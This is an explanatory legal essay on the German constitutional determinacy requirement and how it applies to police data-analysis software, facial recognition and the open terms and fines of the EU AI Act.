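# The German Bestimmtheitsgebot (legal determinacy) and vague AI regulation

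## What German constitutional law requires of a statute's wording

Under the Bestimmtheitsgebot, or determinacy requirement, German legislatures must write statutes precisely enough to guide the officials who apply them, let courts review what those officials do, and let citizens foresee how the law may affect them. This requirement is based on the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), the German constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) enforces it and can strike down federal or state (Länder) statutes that fall short. The Court's English translations call the requirement "specificity".

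Most of the case law concerns nuclear reactors, census forms and wiretaps. It matters for AI because legislators who regulate a fast-changing technology tend to choose open words, and the AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, uses many of them, such as "appropriate" and "significant". Lawyers call such a word an indeterminate legal term because authorities and courts have to specify its meaning. German law allows these terms, but how much a legislature may leave open depends largely on what the statute allows the state to do to people.

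### Three bases in the Basic Law

Article 20(3) of the Basic Law binds the legislature to the constitution, and the executive and the courts to law and justice. It does not mention precision. The Bundesverfassungsgericht derives the requirement of precision from the rule of law, which the article expresses, and applies it to statutes of every kind. Often the court derives it from the fundamental right at stake instead. In a 2005 judgment on wiretapping in Lower Saxony, for example, it located the requirement in Article 10, which protects the secrecy of post and telecommunications. This general version of the requirement is flexible, and most of the argument is about how flexible it is.

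Article 80(1) allows parliament to delegate rule-making by authorising the government or a minister to issue ordinances, which are binding rules ranking below statutes. The authorising statute must itself fix the content, purpose and scope of that power. Courts do not require it to state these expressly, as long as ordinary interpretation makes them clear. Article 20(3) contains no comparable list of what a statute must specify.

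Article 103(2) is the strictest of the three. The state may punish an act only if the law made it punishable before the person acted, and the Court applies the same rule to regulatory fines. A court may not use analogy to extend an offence beyond its wording against the accused, however sensible the result would be. In *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016), the Bundesverfassungsgericht held unconstitutional a penal clause on beef labelling that referred to other rules, including EU law.

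### The general test, and two neighbouring rules

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 14 November 2024* (2024), from a case about secret police observation in North Rhine-Westphalia, state the general test. A legislature must draft as specifically as the subject matter and the purpose of the law allow. The wording is specific enough if lawyers can settle the remaining doubts by established methods, which in German practice means looking at the wording, context, drafting history and purpose.

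The remaining doubts must also not endanger the foreseeability of official action or a court's ability to review it, a limit that Moini (2025), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, takes from earlier decisions. The document is a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's police law, drafted by a lawyer at the civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. As a party's brief, it cites case law chosen to support its side, but its account of the general test matches the Court's 2024 text.

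The requirement described so far concerns whether officials and judges can find usable standards in the statute. Clarity of norms (Normenklarheit) requires that the people affected by a provision be able to understand what it allows and adapt to it. The Court usually names the two requirements together, but a provision can meet one and fail the other. For example, a specialist may be able to work out from four cross-references exactly when an agency may pass on a file, while the person the file is about may be unable to do so.

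In the census judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (1983) recognised a right to informational self-determination, which is the right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. The Court reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them will start to avoid conduct that might attract attention, such as joining an assembly. Any restriction of the right therefore needs a statutory basis that makes the restriction's conditions and scope clear to citizens.

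The 1983 Census Act required residents to answer questions about population, occupation, housing and workplaces or face a fine. The Court found this part clear enough, although it demanded extra procedural safeguards. It rightly adapted the test to the subject matter, because nobody can list every use of statistics in advance, and strictly limiting how the answers could be used would have defeated the purpose of the census.

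Section 9 of the Act let municipalities correct their civil registers with the census answers, and it let authorities pass on data without names that could still be traced to individuals. For some of these transfers, a reader could not tell whether the data would be used only for statistics or also for ordinary administration. The Court voided three of the section's subsections, partly for this reason. It voided the register comparison despite a ban on using the answers against the people who gave them. The Court upheld a fourth subsection, which allowed data to be shared for scientific purposes without names or addresses.

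The essential-matters doctrine (Wesentlichkeitstheorie) requires parliament itself to settle the questions essential to fundamental rights and allows it to delegate only the rest. The doctrine largely overlaps with determinacy and clarity, which concern wording, because a parliament that enacts an empty phrase has in effect left the decision to whoever applies it. But a clearly worded statute can still violate the doctrine. Everyone could understand a statute under which "the minister sets the threshold for wiretaps", but it would delegate a decision that parliament must make itself.

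### Kalkar: when open wording protects people

Both questions came up in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in light of the state of science and technology. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a reactor this dangerous, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

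The Court disagreed. Whether Germany should permit nuclear power at all was an essential matter, and parliament had decided it by statute. The level of safety was something parliament could describe in open terms, and the Court compared the formulas available:

- A statute can refer to "generally recognized technical rules". An agency then only has to find out what most practitioners think, but the law lags behind the technology.
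- It can refer to the "state of the art", which does not wait for general recognition. Agencies and courts then find it harder to establish the relevant facts.
- It can refer to existing scientific knowledge, as the Atomic Energy Act did, which demands a still greater effort to keep up.

All of these shift work from the legislature to agencies and, if someone sues, to courts. The Court accepted this because rigid rules, even if someone could write them, would hold back technical development and with it safety. It considered some legal uncertainty tolerable where the alternative is an impractical rule or no rule.

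In Kalkar, open wording benefited the people at risk, because each advance in safety knowledge raised what the operator had to do. The licence was also visible enough for a neighbour to challenge it. Defenders of open wording in technology law will cite Kalkar, but secret police photography differs in both respects, since open wording does not benefit the person photographed and the measure is not visible enough for that person to challenge.

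### The graver the interference, the more precise the statute

In Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court tied the necessary degree of precision to the subject matter and the intensity of the regulation. The later police cases turned this into a sliding scale, on which a graver interference requires a more precise statute. The gravity of an interference depends, among other things, on how many people it affects, how long it lasts, how much it reveals about a personality, and whether it is secret. In its 2024 order, the Court placed an isolated photograph at the low to medium end. It considered long-term observation combined with recorded images at least serious, and an attempt to capture as much as possible of what a person says and does graver still. The rights a measure affects also matter. In June 2025, the Court held that a covert search of a device that also captures ongoing communications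 must satisfy both the fundamental right protecting IT systems and the one protecting telecommunications.

The more serious an interference with rights is, the more precise the statute must be. Many police statutes, for example, allow data collection where it is "necessary" to prevent crime. If the interference is less serious, courts may uphold such a provision by reading "necessary" to require a specific danger. If it is grave, courts may not supply the threshold this way, and the legislature must write it into the statute.

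The scale is easy to confuse with proportionality, the separate rule that an interference must not outweigh its purpose. Proportionality governs how high the threshold for police action must be, while determinacy requires the statute to state that threshold. As the Court noted in 2005, a defect in wording tends to affect the proportionality assessment too, because nobody can weigh an interference against a danger that the statute does not describe.

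### Why secret measures face the strictest version

The general clause in a German police act lets the police take the measures necessary to avert a danger to "public safety". This term is open, but it works because long use has given it content. It covers the legal order, the rights and interests of individuals, and the functioning of state institutions. The danger must also be specific, meaning that harm must be sufficiently likely in the case at hand and within a foreseeable time.

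Courts clarify what counts as a danger through ordinary cases. An officer orders someone off a square, that person sues, and a court rules on whether there was a danger. Later officers and courts start from that ruling. By 2024 the Constitutional Court could use the "specific danger" of the general clauses as a reference point for powers of a different kind, including surveillance.

In the 2024 order, the Court argues that secrecy disrupts the second step of this mechanism. People who never learn that the police watched them do not sue, so practice and judicial review can do little to make the statute more precise. The legislature must therefore be more precise at the outset. This argument seems hard to rebut, because the alternative is to trust the police to narrow their own powers by interpretation, which the Court regards as suspect under the rule of law.

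The doctrine took shape two decades earlier. The customs authorities had a power to monitor mail and telecommunications to prevent offences. In *Leitsätze zum Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 3. März 2004* (2004), the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that such preventive powers must be no less determinate than powers to avert a danger or to prosecute a crime. Within months, the Bundesregierung (federal government) responded with a bill to rewrite the power, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung der präventiven Telekommunikations- und Postüberwachung* (2004). The new law described concrete acts of preparation that could justify surveillance.

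Lower Saxony's police act allowed the police to tap a person's telephone if facts justified the assumption that this person would commit offences of considerable importance, and to tap that person's contacts as well. In 2005 the Bundesverfassungsgericht examined the provision almost word by word. It found "facts" precise enough taken alone, since the word excluded hunches and general experience. The list of important offences was precise where it named them, but not where it added others "comparable" to them. The rule on contacts left unclear both who counted as a future offender and who was close enough to such a person to provide clues.

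The main problem was how the statute dealt with future offences. At such an early stage, the same behaviour can be harmless or the beginning of a crime, but the statute did not specify which signs counted, how likely the crime had to be, or when it had to be expected. The police had to make up those standards themselves. The Court required that people be able to see on what occasions and under what conditions their conduct carries a risk of surveillance, though not that they be able to predict a particular wiretap.

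When a warrant is required, a judge checks each measure before it starts, and the Court accepted that this can make an open provision easier to tolerate. But a judge needs a standard in the statute to apply, and under this provision judges would have had to guess, as the police did.

Nineteen years later the Court reviewed nearly the same formula. North Rhine-Westphalia allowed police to observe people for more than 24 hours, or on more than two days, and to photograph them covertly, if facts supported the assumption that someone "wants to commit" considerable offences. In July 2015 the police watched a man with convictions for extreme violence after his release from prison, and photographed a woman who had temporarily sheltered him. They told her afterwards, and she sued. After three administrative courts had heard the case, the Constitutional Court held in November 2024 that the combined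 power was neither proportionate nor sufficiently specific. A lower court had tried to uphold it by reading a stricter threshold into "facts" and "necessary". The Constitutional Court rejected this approach because the statute itself must be specific when the interference is this grave.

This took more than nine years in a case where the police notified the person affected, which suggests that correction is slow even when the mechanism is working.

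A Bavarian decision of 2025 fits the same pattern, because it upheld an open clause that does not cover the kind of measure for which the federal Court demands precision. The clause gives the police general powers that apply before a specific danger exists. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *VerfGH München, Entscheidung v. 13.03.2025* (2025) found it compatible with the determinacy requirement of the Bavarian constitution and stressed that it gives no basis for secret measures. The court's press release added that the clause is proportionate only if read narrowly, so that it excludes deep intrusions into informational self-determination. The decision applies Bavarian constitutional law and does not settle what the Basic Law requires.

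### Does precision make statutes unreadable?

The usual objection is that these requirements produce bad statutes. After each decision, a legislature adds a threshold, a list of offences or a cross-reference, until only specialists can follow the text and the citizens the rule should help cannot. The objection has some force. In 2024, the Court had to cite two sections, a numbered item in each, and two "alternatives" within one of them to identify the one combined power under review.

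In a case about evading the EU milk levy, the Bundesverfassungsgericht said that even in criminal law, legislatures must not overdo determinacy, because statutes would become too rigid and too tied to particular cases to cope with the variety of life. General clauses are therefore not always objectionable in criminal law. The court's *§§ 20, 21 BVerfSchG partiell verfassungswidrig* (2022), on data that the domestic intelligence service passes to other authorities, contains a similar compromise on cross-references, under which clarity of norms limits chains of references but does not rule them out. Moini reports the court's reasoning that a reference can keep a statute from growing so long that nobody understands it, and that the assessment may take into account who has to read the provision. Confusing cascades of references remain unconstitutional, and dynamic references, which incorporate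 later amendments to the text they cite, are subject to separate limits.

This is a sensible compromise, though it moves some of the length into another statute. The Court's 2024 remedy is a better reply, even if the Court did not present it as one. It let the North Rhine-Westphalian power continue until the end of 2025 at the latest, but added the condition that there be at least an identifiable danger. This means facts must indicate what kind of incident may occur within a foreseeable time and which particular persons are likely to be involved. The old provision was already long but lacked a threshold, which can be stated briefly.

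The reply is weak in one respect. "Identifiable danger" also gets its meaning from case law, so a lay reader of a police act would need a law report to understand it. The legislature can avoid that by copying the Court's conditions into the statute, which would add perhaps two sentences.

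## Police powers to use automated data analysis and facial recognition

The threshold of an identifiable danger was also decisive in the leading German case on police software, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023). The case concerned two nearly identical provisions, section 25a of Hesse's police act and section 49 of Hamburg's act on police data processing. Both let the police use software to link and search personal data that the authorities had already stored.

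### What Hesse and Hamburg allowed

Each provision had two clauses. One allowed analysis to avert a danger to certain legally protected interests. The other allowed it to prevent serious offences listed in the Code of Criminal Procedure, and required only a "justified individual case", not a danger. Under either clause, the police could look for connections between people, groups, organisations and objects, filter out what seemed insignificant, and evaluate the data statistically.

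Hesse enacted its provision in 2018 for software that its police were already using. The state had bought Gotham from the US company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. The program automatically took in three police databases. One was the case management system, which holds complaints, accident reports and notes, including data on witnesses and people who report crimes. Officers could add other material, such as the contents of seized phones. At the oral hearing in December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access and that the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these fell under the clause on preventing offences. Hamburg had not yet used its provision.

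The states had good reason to want this power, because police records were kept in separate systems with different users and rules. Hesse pointed to the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had exposed poor information sharing. The Court accepted that the analysis served a legitimate purpose and could reveal signs of planned crimes that officers would otherwise miss, but it objected that the laws set too low a threshold for using the software.

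### How the Court reached its result

Automated analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data the software processes, even if the police collected the data lawfully. German law already had a rule called purpose limitation, which ties later uses of data to the purpose of the original collection or requires a new justification. The Court considered this rule insufficient on its own. The rule dates from a time when people linked records by hand and could process only a limited number. Software can process far more and can produce knowledge that no single record contained, such as a profile of someone's movements or relationships.

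How grave this additional interference is depends mainly on which data the software may use and what it may do with them. The legislature controls both, so it can choose among different combinations of power and threshold:

- If the analysis reveals no more than officers could realistically have found by slower manual work, purpose limitation alone may be enough.
- If the interference is more than that but not serious, the statute must require an identifiable danger to interests of at least considerable weight, or else reserve the power for particularly weighty interests.
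- If the interference is serious, the statute must require an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state.

The two provisions belonged in the last group. They set almost no limits on the data, and their wording allowed data mining, self-learning systems and automated ratings of how dangerous a person is. The states replied that their police did not do these things and that some of them were not yet technically possible. The Court held that the gravity of a power depends on what the law permits, including uses that only later technology makes possible. The requirement of a "justified individual case" therefore fell far short of the necessary threshold.

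The Court declared Hamburg's clause on preventing offences void but allowed Hesse's to continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest. It did so because the power might be important for police work in Hesse, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). In the meantime, police in Hesse could use the power only if specific facts supported a suspicion that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, and if they expected similar offences endangering life, limb or the security of the state. Officers had to justify each use in writing and could not use data from wiretaps, informants or similarly intrusive sources. The Court did not review the clauses on averting a danger, so they stayed in force.

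### What determinacy had to do with it

The provisions violated proportionality because their threshold was too low for such a serious interference. Determinacy mattered earlier in the analysis, when the Court assessed how serious the interference was. Both states argued that various restraints made it less serious than it appeared, but the Court disregarded restraints that the law did not state clearly.

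Hamburg's legislature had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" (Auswertung) to show that it did not want self-learning algorithms, but the Court saw no significant difference between the two words. Hesse's police said they ran an analysis only after a suspected offence, and the state had a system of graded access rights, but the statute included neither restraint. Hesse's general rule on purpose limitation might have kept much of the case management data out of the analysis, but the authorities did not agree on whether it applied. The state's data protection commissioner assumed in writing that it did not, but at the hearing agreed with the ministry that it did.

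The phrase "individual case" was too vague. Hesse's interior minister had taken it to mean a "procedure or project linked to an investigation", but it could also be read more narrowly to mean a single investigation. The Court added that neither reading would have met the threshold, so clarifying the phrase alone would not have saved the provision.

### What parliament must settle itself

The Court also explained that a legislature could allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, but only if it made the interference much milder and set the basic limits in the statute itself. The statute must specify which datasets the police may load into the platform and how far they may do so automatically. It must exclude data from bugged homes and covert computer searches, set basic limits on the degree of automation, and expressly rule out self-learning systems. Excluding automated ratings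 of how dangerous people are counts in the power's favour only if the statute states the exclusion.

Parliament may leave technical and organisational detail to the authorities, because such rules need frequent updating, but it must require them to set out their criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. A data protection officer can then compare what the police do with the published criteria, which makes up for the lack of lawsuits against secret measures.

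The Federal Constitutional Court left open whether parliament must also limit data and methods when the statute already requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. It said that self-learning systems require special safeguards, but did not otherwise decide which safeguards the police need when they use AI. A statute that allows analysis before such a danger is identifiable must therefore expressly exclude self-learning systems, but the judgment does not ban AI from police work altogether.

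### Bavaria's attempt to comply

Bavaria took the judgment into account when it drafted Article 61a of the Bavarian Police Tasks Act, which has applied since August 2024. The article covers VeRA, a platform also based on Gotham, and bans self-learning systems, fully automated decisions, and automatic matching with the internet and social media. Only selected and trained staff may use the platform, and it may display only results that match the search terms.

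In outline, Article 61a lets the police automatically merge personal data from their own systems, and process further data in connection with them, as far as this is necessary to avert a danger that is at least "impending". In July 2025, eight people challenged the provision before the Federal Constitutional Court in the complaint drafted by Moini. One disputed phrase is "soweit erforderlich" (as far as necessary).

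According to Moini, it is unclear whether "as far as necessary" applies to the merging or only to the further data. If it applies to the merging, the police need an impending danger before they join any databases. If it applies only to the further data, they could arguably keep a permanent pool of merged data and wait for a reason to search it. The difference is large in practice. On 30 August 2022, Bavaria's case management system held 38,659,637 entries for persons across 21,849,507 cases. There were about three times as many of these entries as people in the state, so many people must appear more than once. Most of the people recorded were witnesses, victims or sources of information, not suspects.

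This objection to the wording is a good one. A court could probably settle the question by ordinary interpretation, which may be enough for determinacy. Clarity of norms is harder to satisfy, because people should be able to tell from the text whether the police may merge their data without specific cause.

Moini also objects that "necessary" only repeats the proportionality check every police measure must pass. It does, but that does not make the phrase vague. In 2023 the Court accepted that a case-by-case check can refine a threshold the statute has already set. Whether the phrase is adequate therefore depends on the threshold it refers to, which is an impending danger. Bavaria defines impending danger in the general clause that the Bavarian Constitutional Court upheld in March 2025 on a narrow reading. Moini argues that this definition lets the police start analysis at signs of preparation,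 before they know who is involved, whereas an identifiable danger must point to particular persons. If that is right, Article 61a is disproportionate, however clearly it is written.

The ban on self-learning systems applies to the merging and processing of data, so the software may not keep learning while the police use it. Moini argues that this still permits a model that learned from data beforehand and no longer changes. Such a model can be as hard to scrutinise as one that keeps learning, and the Court warned in 2023 that even rigidly programmed systems can be opaque. According to Bavaria's explanatory memorandum, officers, not the software, evaluate the facts. The article states no such limit and gives "new insights" as the aim of the analysis. This seems to repeat Hamburg's mistake, because the limit is in the legislature's intentions but not in the text of the law. However, Moini cites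 a legal commentator, Benamor, who takes the opposite view.

Bavaria's ban on fully automated decisions refers to Article 11 of the EU directive on data protection in policing. Moini regards this as a dynamic reference, which would let the EU legislature change the scope of the ban. The reference may also be circular, since Article 11 allows automated decisions where national law permits them with suitable safeguards.

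Even if Bavaria rewrote every unclear phrase, the complaint's other objections would remain, including the use of data on uninvolved people, the use of the software to protect mere property, and weak outside supervision. When Moini filed the complaint, one challenge to North Rhine-Westphalia's law and another to Hesse's revised provision were already pending before the Court.

### Live facial recognition and the AI Act

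Federal law has since moved from searching stored records to identifying people as they walk past a camera. After a vote in July 2026, taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) listed real-time biometric matching, checks without specific cause and the use of AI among the planned powers of the Federal Police, which guards borders and railway stations. That vote went wrong. According to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), the reform had failed before, in the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) in 2021 and when the governing coalition collapsed in 2024.

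On 25 September 2026 the Bundestag repeated the final vote, by roll call and without debate (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). This time the bill won the required majority of all members (ntv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026). The Bundesrat also agreed to it (Rhein-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act restricts what such a law may allow. Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The police may use it to search for missing persons and particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to locate or identify suspects in listed serious offences.

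Paragraphs 2 to 7 of the article set conditions for these exceptions. The police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, though in urgent cases they may register it later. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if the request fails, they must stop and delete the data. They must report each use to the supervisory authorities, which report annually to the European Commission. The Commission publishes overall figures.

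Paragraph 5 contains the condition closest to a determinacy requirement. The exceptions do not give the police any power by themselves. A member state that wants to use them must adopt detailed rules on how the police request, obtain and use approvals, and on supervision. It must also specify which of the permitted purposes and offences its law covers. EU law thus requires a precise national statute here, much as German constitutional law does.

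Copying the AI Act's exceptions for live facial recognition into German law might still not satisfy the Basic Law. The Act lets member states allow fewer uses or none, so the Federal Constitutional Court can review Germany's decision to use an exception. The terrorism exception, for example, covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat and does not require facts that point to particular persons. If the Court treats live facial recognition as a serious covert interference, the German statute will need a narrower threshold.

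### The federal drafts and the case for technology-neutral law

The government has also proposed a package of three drafts, separate from the reform passed on 25 September. They would amend the Federal Police Act, the act on the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Code of Criminal Procedure. They would let the BKA and the Federal Police search the internet for faces and automatically analyse large amounts of data. Sections 98d and 98e of the draft Code of Criminal Procedure contain the corresponding powers for criminal investigations. The Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts on the package on 21 September 2026. Köver (2026) reported in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that nearly all of them, apart from the police representatives, wanted changes.

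Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, called the powers up to date and praised their "technology-open" wording. Alexander Poitz, the police union's deputy chair, said the draft clearly separates publicly accessible data from protected private communication and allows access to sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions.

Critics of technology-neutral wording tend to understate the case for it. A statute that names a technique can become outdated before the police acquire the software, and it may tie them to an old tool when a more accurate one exists. The Court accepted open wording for similar reasons in its Kalkar decision on nuclear safety, and in 2023 it conceded that technical rules for data analysis need frequent updates.

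But under the 2023 judgment, a power with open wording needs a high threshold. The Court judges a power by everything the text permits, including the use of future technology, so it treats a power with open wording as a grave interference. A legislature may thus be able to write a technology-neutral power if it restricts that power to identifiable dangers to life or similarly weighty interests, but the Court left open whether this would be enough.

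Many useful limits do not depend on the technology used. A rule that software may not rate how dangerous a person is would apply to both a spreadsheet and a neural network. The required exclusion of "self-learning systems", by contrast, names a type of technology, and the Bavarian dispute over models trained in advance shows how quickly such a term causes problems. The police side's best argument against the Court's list concerns this exclusion. Limits on what software may produce, and a requirement that officers be able to trace how it reached a result, would probably last longer.

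Most of the criticism Köver reports from the hearing was not about wording. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, considered the thresholds and procedural safeguards for the internet face search insufficient, which is an argument about proportionality. He also disputed the government's view that earlier rulings on video surveillance and number-plate scanning also apply to facial recognition. On automated data analysis, he said basic work was still missing.

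Pia Sombetzki of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued that the drafts conflict with the Basic Law and EU law. The AI Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting images from the internet without a specific target. An expert opinion for AlgorithmWatch and the Bundestag's research service both concluded that a face search of the internet cannot work without such a database. Link answered that the police could use an outside provider, such as the face search engine PimEyes, without collecting the images themselves. Köver replied that these providers break the same ban. If so, more precise drafting would not solve the problem, because the police would still depend on a database that EU law prohibits.

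## Open-ended terms and fines in the EU AI Act

Companies that build or use AI in Germany also face open-ended legal terms, mostly from the EU. The AI Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's overview *Bußgelder der KI-VO* (2024). If the German parliament had written the prohibitions behind these fines, they would have to satisfy Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, the strictest version of the determinacy requirement. Because the EU wrote them, a different and somewhat looser test applies.

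### Four open terms and one number

Most of the Act depends on the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Such a system operates "with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Autonomy can be slight and adaptiveness is optional, so the distinction between AI and ordinary software depends on the word "infers". In recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the EU legislature asks for both legal certainty and flexibility (reprinted in Ukrow, *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*). The recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people, but it includes systems that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. An expert system that chains hand-written rules seems to fit both descriptions.

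Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative AI systems if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Recital 5 (EUR-Lex, 2024) specifies that harm may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. Neither the article nor the recital defines how much harm is significant, whether as a sum of money or a degree of injury.

Article 6(3) uses a similar phrase to exempt systems from duties. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, that normally make a system high-risk, but a system avoids this classification if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act gives more guidance here by describing four situations in which the exemption applies, such as when a system performs only a narrow procedural task, and by excluding any system that profiles people. But the provider makes the assessment itself. The original Act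 would have required a short public summary of the provider's reasons, but the EU deleted this requirement in July 2026. Outsiders will therefore have less material showing what "significant" means in practice.

"Systemic risk", defined in Article 3(65), is the most open of the four terms. It covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or foreseeable negative effects on, among other things, "society as a whole". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a more capable one.

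Article 51 adds a numerical threshold by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can check this before training starts, which it cannot do with a phrase like "society as a whole". The open term still applies, because the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

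The term "safety component" helps to determine whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk under the Act. In recital 7 of the amending regulation, *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, the EU legislature conceded that the definition of this term lacked the precision providers needed to classify their systems. It rewrote the definition but left the four terms above unchanged.

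The same amendment shows that the EU can draft narrowly. It added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban sets out what valid consent requires and exempts edits that expose no more of the body than the original. But the provider of a general image generator must take "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, another open term.

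Not all German criticism of the Act concerns determinacy. The Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), an overview by parliament's research staff, explains the definition of an AI system without questioning its precision, but cites an essay by Vasel whose title refers to the "seven sins and deficits" of European AI regulation.

### Why the Constitutional Court cannot simply void the Act

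The first obstacle is the primacy of EU law. The Court of Justice held in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that Community law prevails over conflicting national law, and in *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970) that this includes national constitutions. If each state could review EU regulations under its own constitution, a regulation might apply in some states and not in others. Article 23 of the Basic Law lets Germany transfer powers to the EU, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepts primacy on that basis, within limits it sets itself.

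In 1974 the Constitutional Court reserved the right to review Community law against German fundamental rights. In its *Solange II* decision of 1986, it said it would not exercise that right as long as (*solange*) European institutions generally protect fundamental rights to an essentially equivalent degree. A complaint that one provision of the AI Act is vague therefore fails at the start, because the complainant would have to show that the level of protection in the EU as a whole has fallen too low.

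In *Right to be Forgotten II* (2019), the Constitutional Court for the first time reviewed a German judgment against the EU Charter instead of the Basic Law, because EU law fully harmonised the matter. The case concerned a woman who wanted a search engine to stop linking to an old television report about her. In a parallel decision the same day, the Court held that the Basic Law remains the primary standard where EU law leaves member states room to choose.

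In its Charter review, the Constitutional Court examines how German authorities and courts apply EU law. It cannot invalidate an EU regulation, because only the Court of Justice can do that. A German court that considers Article 5(1)(a) too vague must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

Apart from the *Solange* reservation, the Constitutional Court can review EU measures on two narrow grounds. The first is that an EU institution has manifestly exceeded its powers, as the court found in 2020 in the case of the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The second is that a measure violates the constitutional identity that Article 79(3) of the Basic Law protects even against amendment. Article 79(3) covers human dignity and the core of the rule of law, but it does not mention Article 103(2). An ordinary dispute about the word "significant" is very unlikely to meet either test.

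### The EU's own test

EU law has its own general principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and obligations, especially where the rules impose burdens. Article 49 of the Charter also prohibits convicting anyone of an act that was not an offence when they committed it. The Court of Justice takes this to mean that the law must define offences and penalties clearly.

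It applies similar reasoning to competition fines, which are not formally criminal. AI Act fines of up to 7% of turnover probably deserve the same treatment, since they are severe and meant to deter. The EU legislature also acknowledged in 2026 that penalties for the new image bans may be criminal in nature.

The leading case on applying a vague rule to new conduct is *AC-Treuhand* (2015). EU competition law prohibits anti-competitive "agreements" and "concerted practices" between companies. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that did not sell the cartel's products but organised meetings for its members and supplied them with data. The consultancy objected that nobody could have read the prohibition to cover a mere adviser.

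The Court of Justice disagreed. A provision is clear enough if people can tell from its wording, and if necessary from the courts' interpretation and legal advice, what will make them liable. Professionals must take particular care in assessing the risks of their business. Courts may clarify an offence case by case, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable at the time. The EU courts had not yet ruled on a consultancy like AC-Treuhand, but the Court held that the firm should have expected liability.

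The German and EU tests both allow open terms and judicial clarification, but they differ in two main ways. German courts treat a law's wording as a firm limit on interpretation, while the Court of Justice puts more weight on what a well-advised business could foresee. Article 103(2) also requires parliament itself to decide what is punishable.

### Who can impose a fine, and which test applies

Germany's implementing act is the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*. Its main part is the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, or KI-MIG. The Bundestag adopted it on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It has been in force since 29 July 2026.

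The KI-MIG (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the default supervisor. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI that the banks and insurers under its control use in regulated business, and product safety authorities continue to supervise their own sectors.

On the case law above, the fines probably divide as follows:

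| Legal basis | Who imposes the fine | Maximum | Test of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 99(3) AI Act: prohibited practices | German authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover | EU Charter, Article 49 |
| Section 15 KI-MIG: mainly information and documentation duties | German authorities | €50,000 | Basic Law, Article 103(2) |
| Article 101 AI Act: general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | EU Charter, Article 49 |
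| Article 75c AI Act: mainly systems built on the provider's own model | The Commission's AI Office | As under Article 99 | EU Charter, Article 49 |

The first row is the most debatable. The EU wrote both the prohibition and the maximum fine, and Section 16 of the KI-MIG applies the German Regulatory Offences Act only to the procedure and related questions. But Article 99(1) requires member states to set rules on penalties, so one could argue that the fine rests on a German decision and must satisfy the Basic Law. The Regulatory Offences Act also contains its own rule against fines without a prior law, which the KI-MIG does not exclude. A German judge could therefore discuss determinacy in a case about Article 5(1)(a), but could not use a German statute to set aside the EU prohibition.

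In its 2016 beef-labelling decision (BVerfGE 143, 38), the German Constitutional Court struck down a penal clause because it let a ministry decide by ordinance which breaches of EU rules were punishable. Section 15 differs because the German parliament chose the offences itself.

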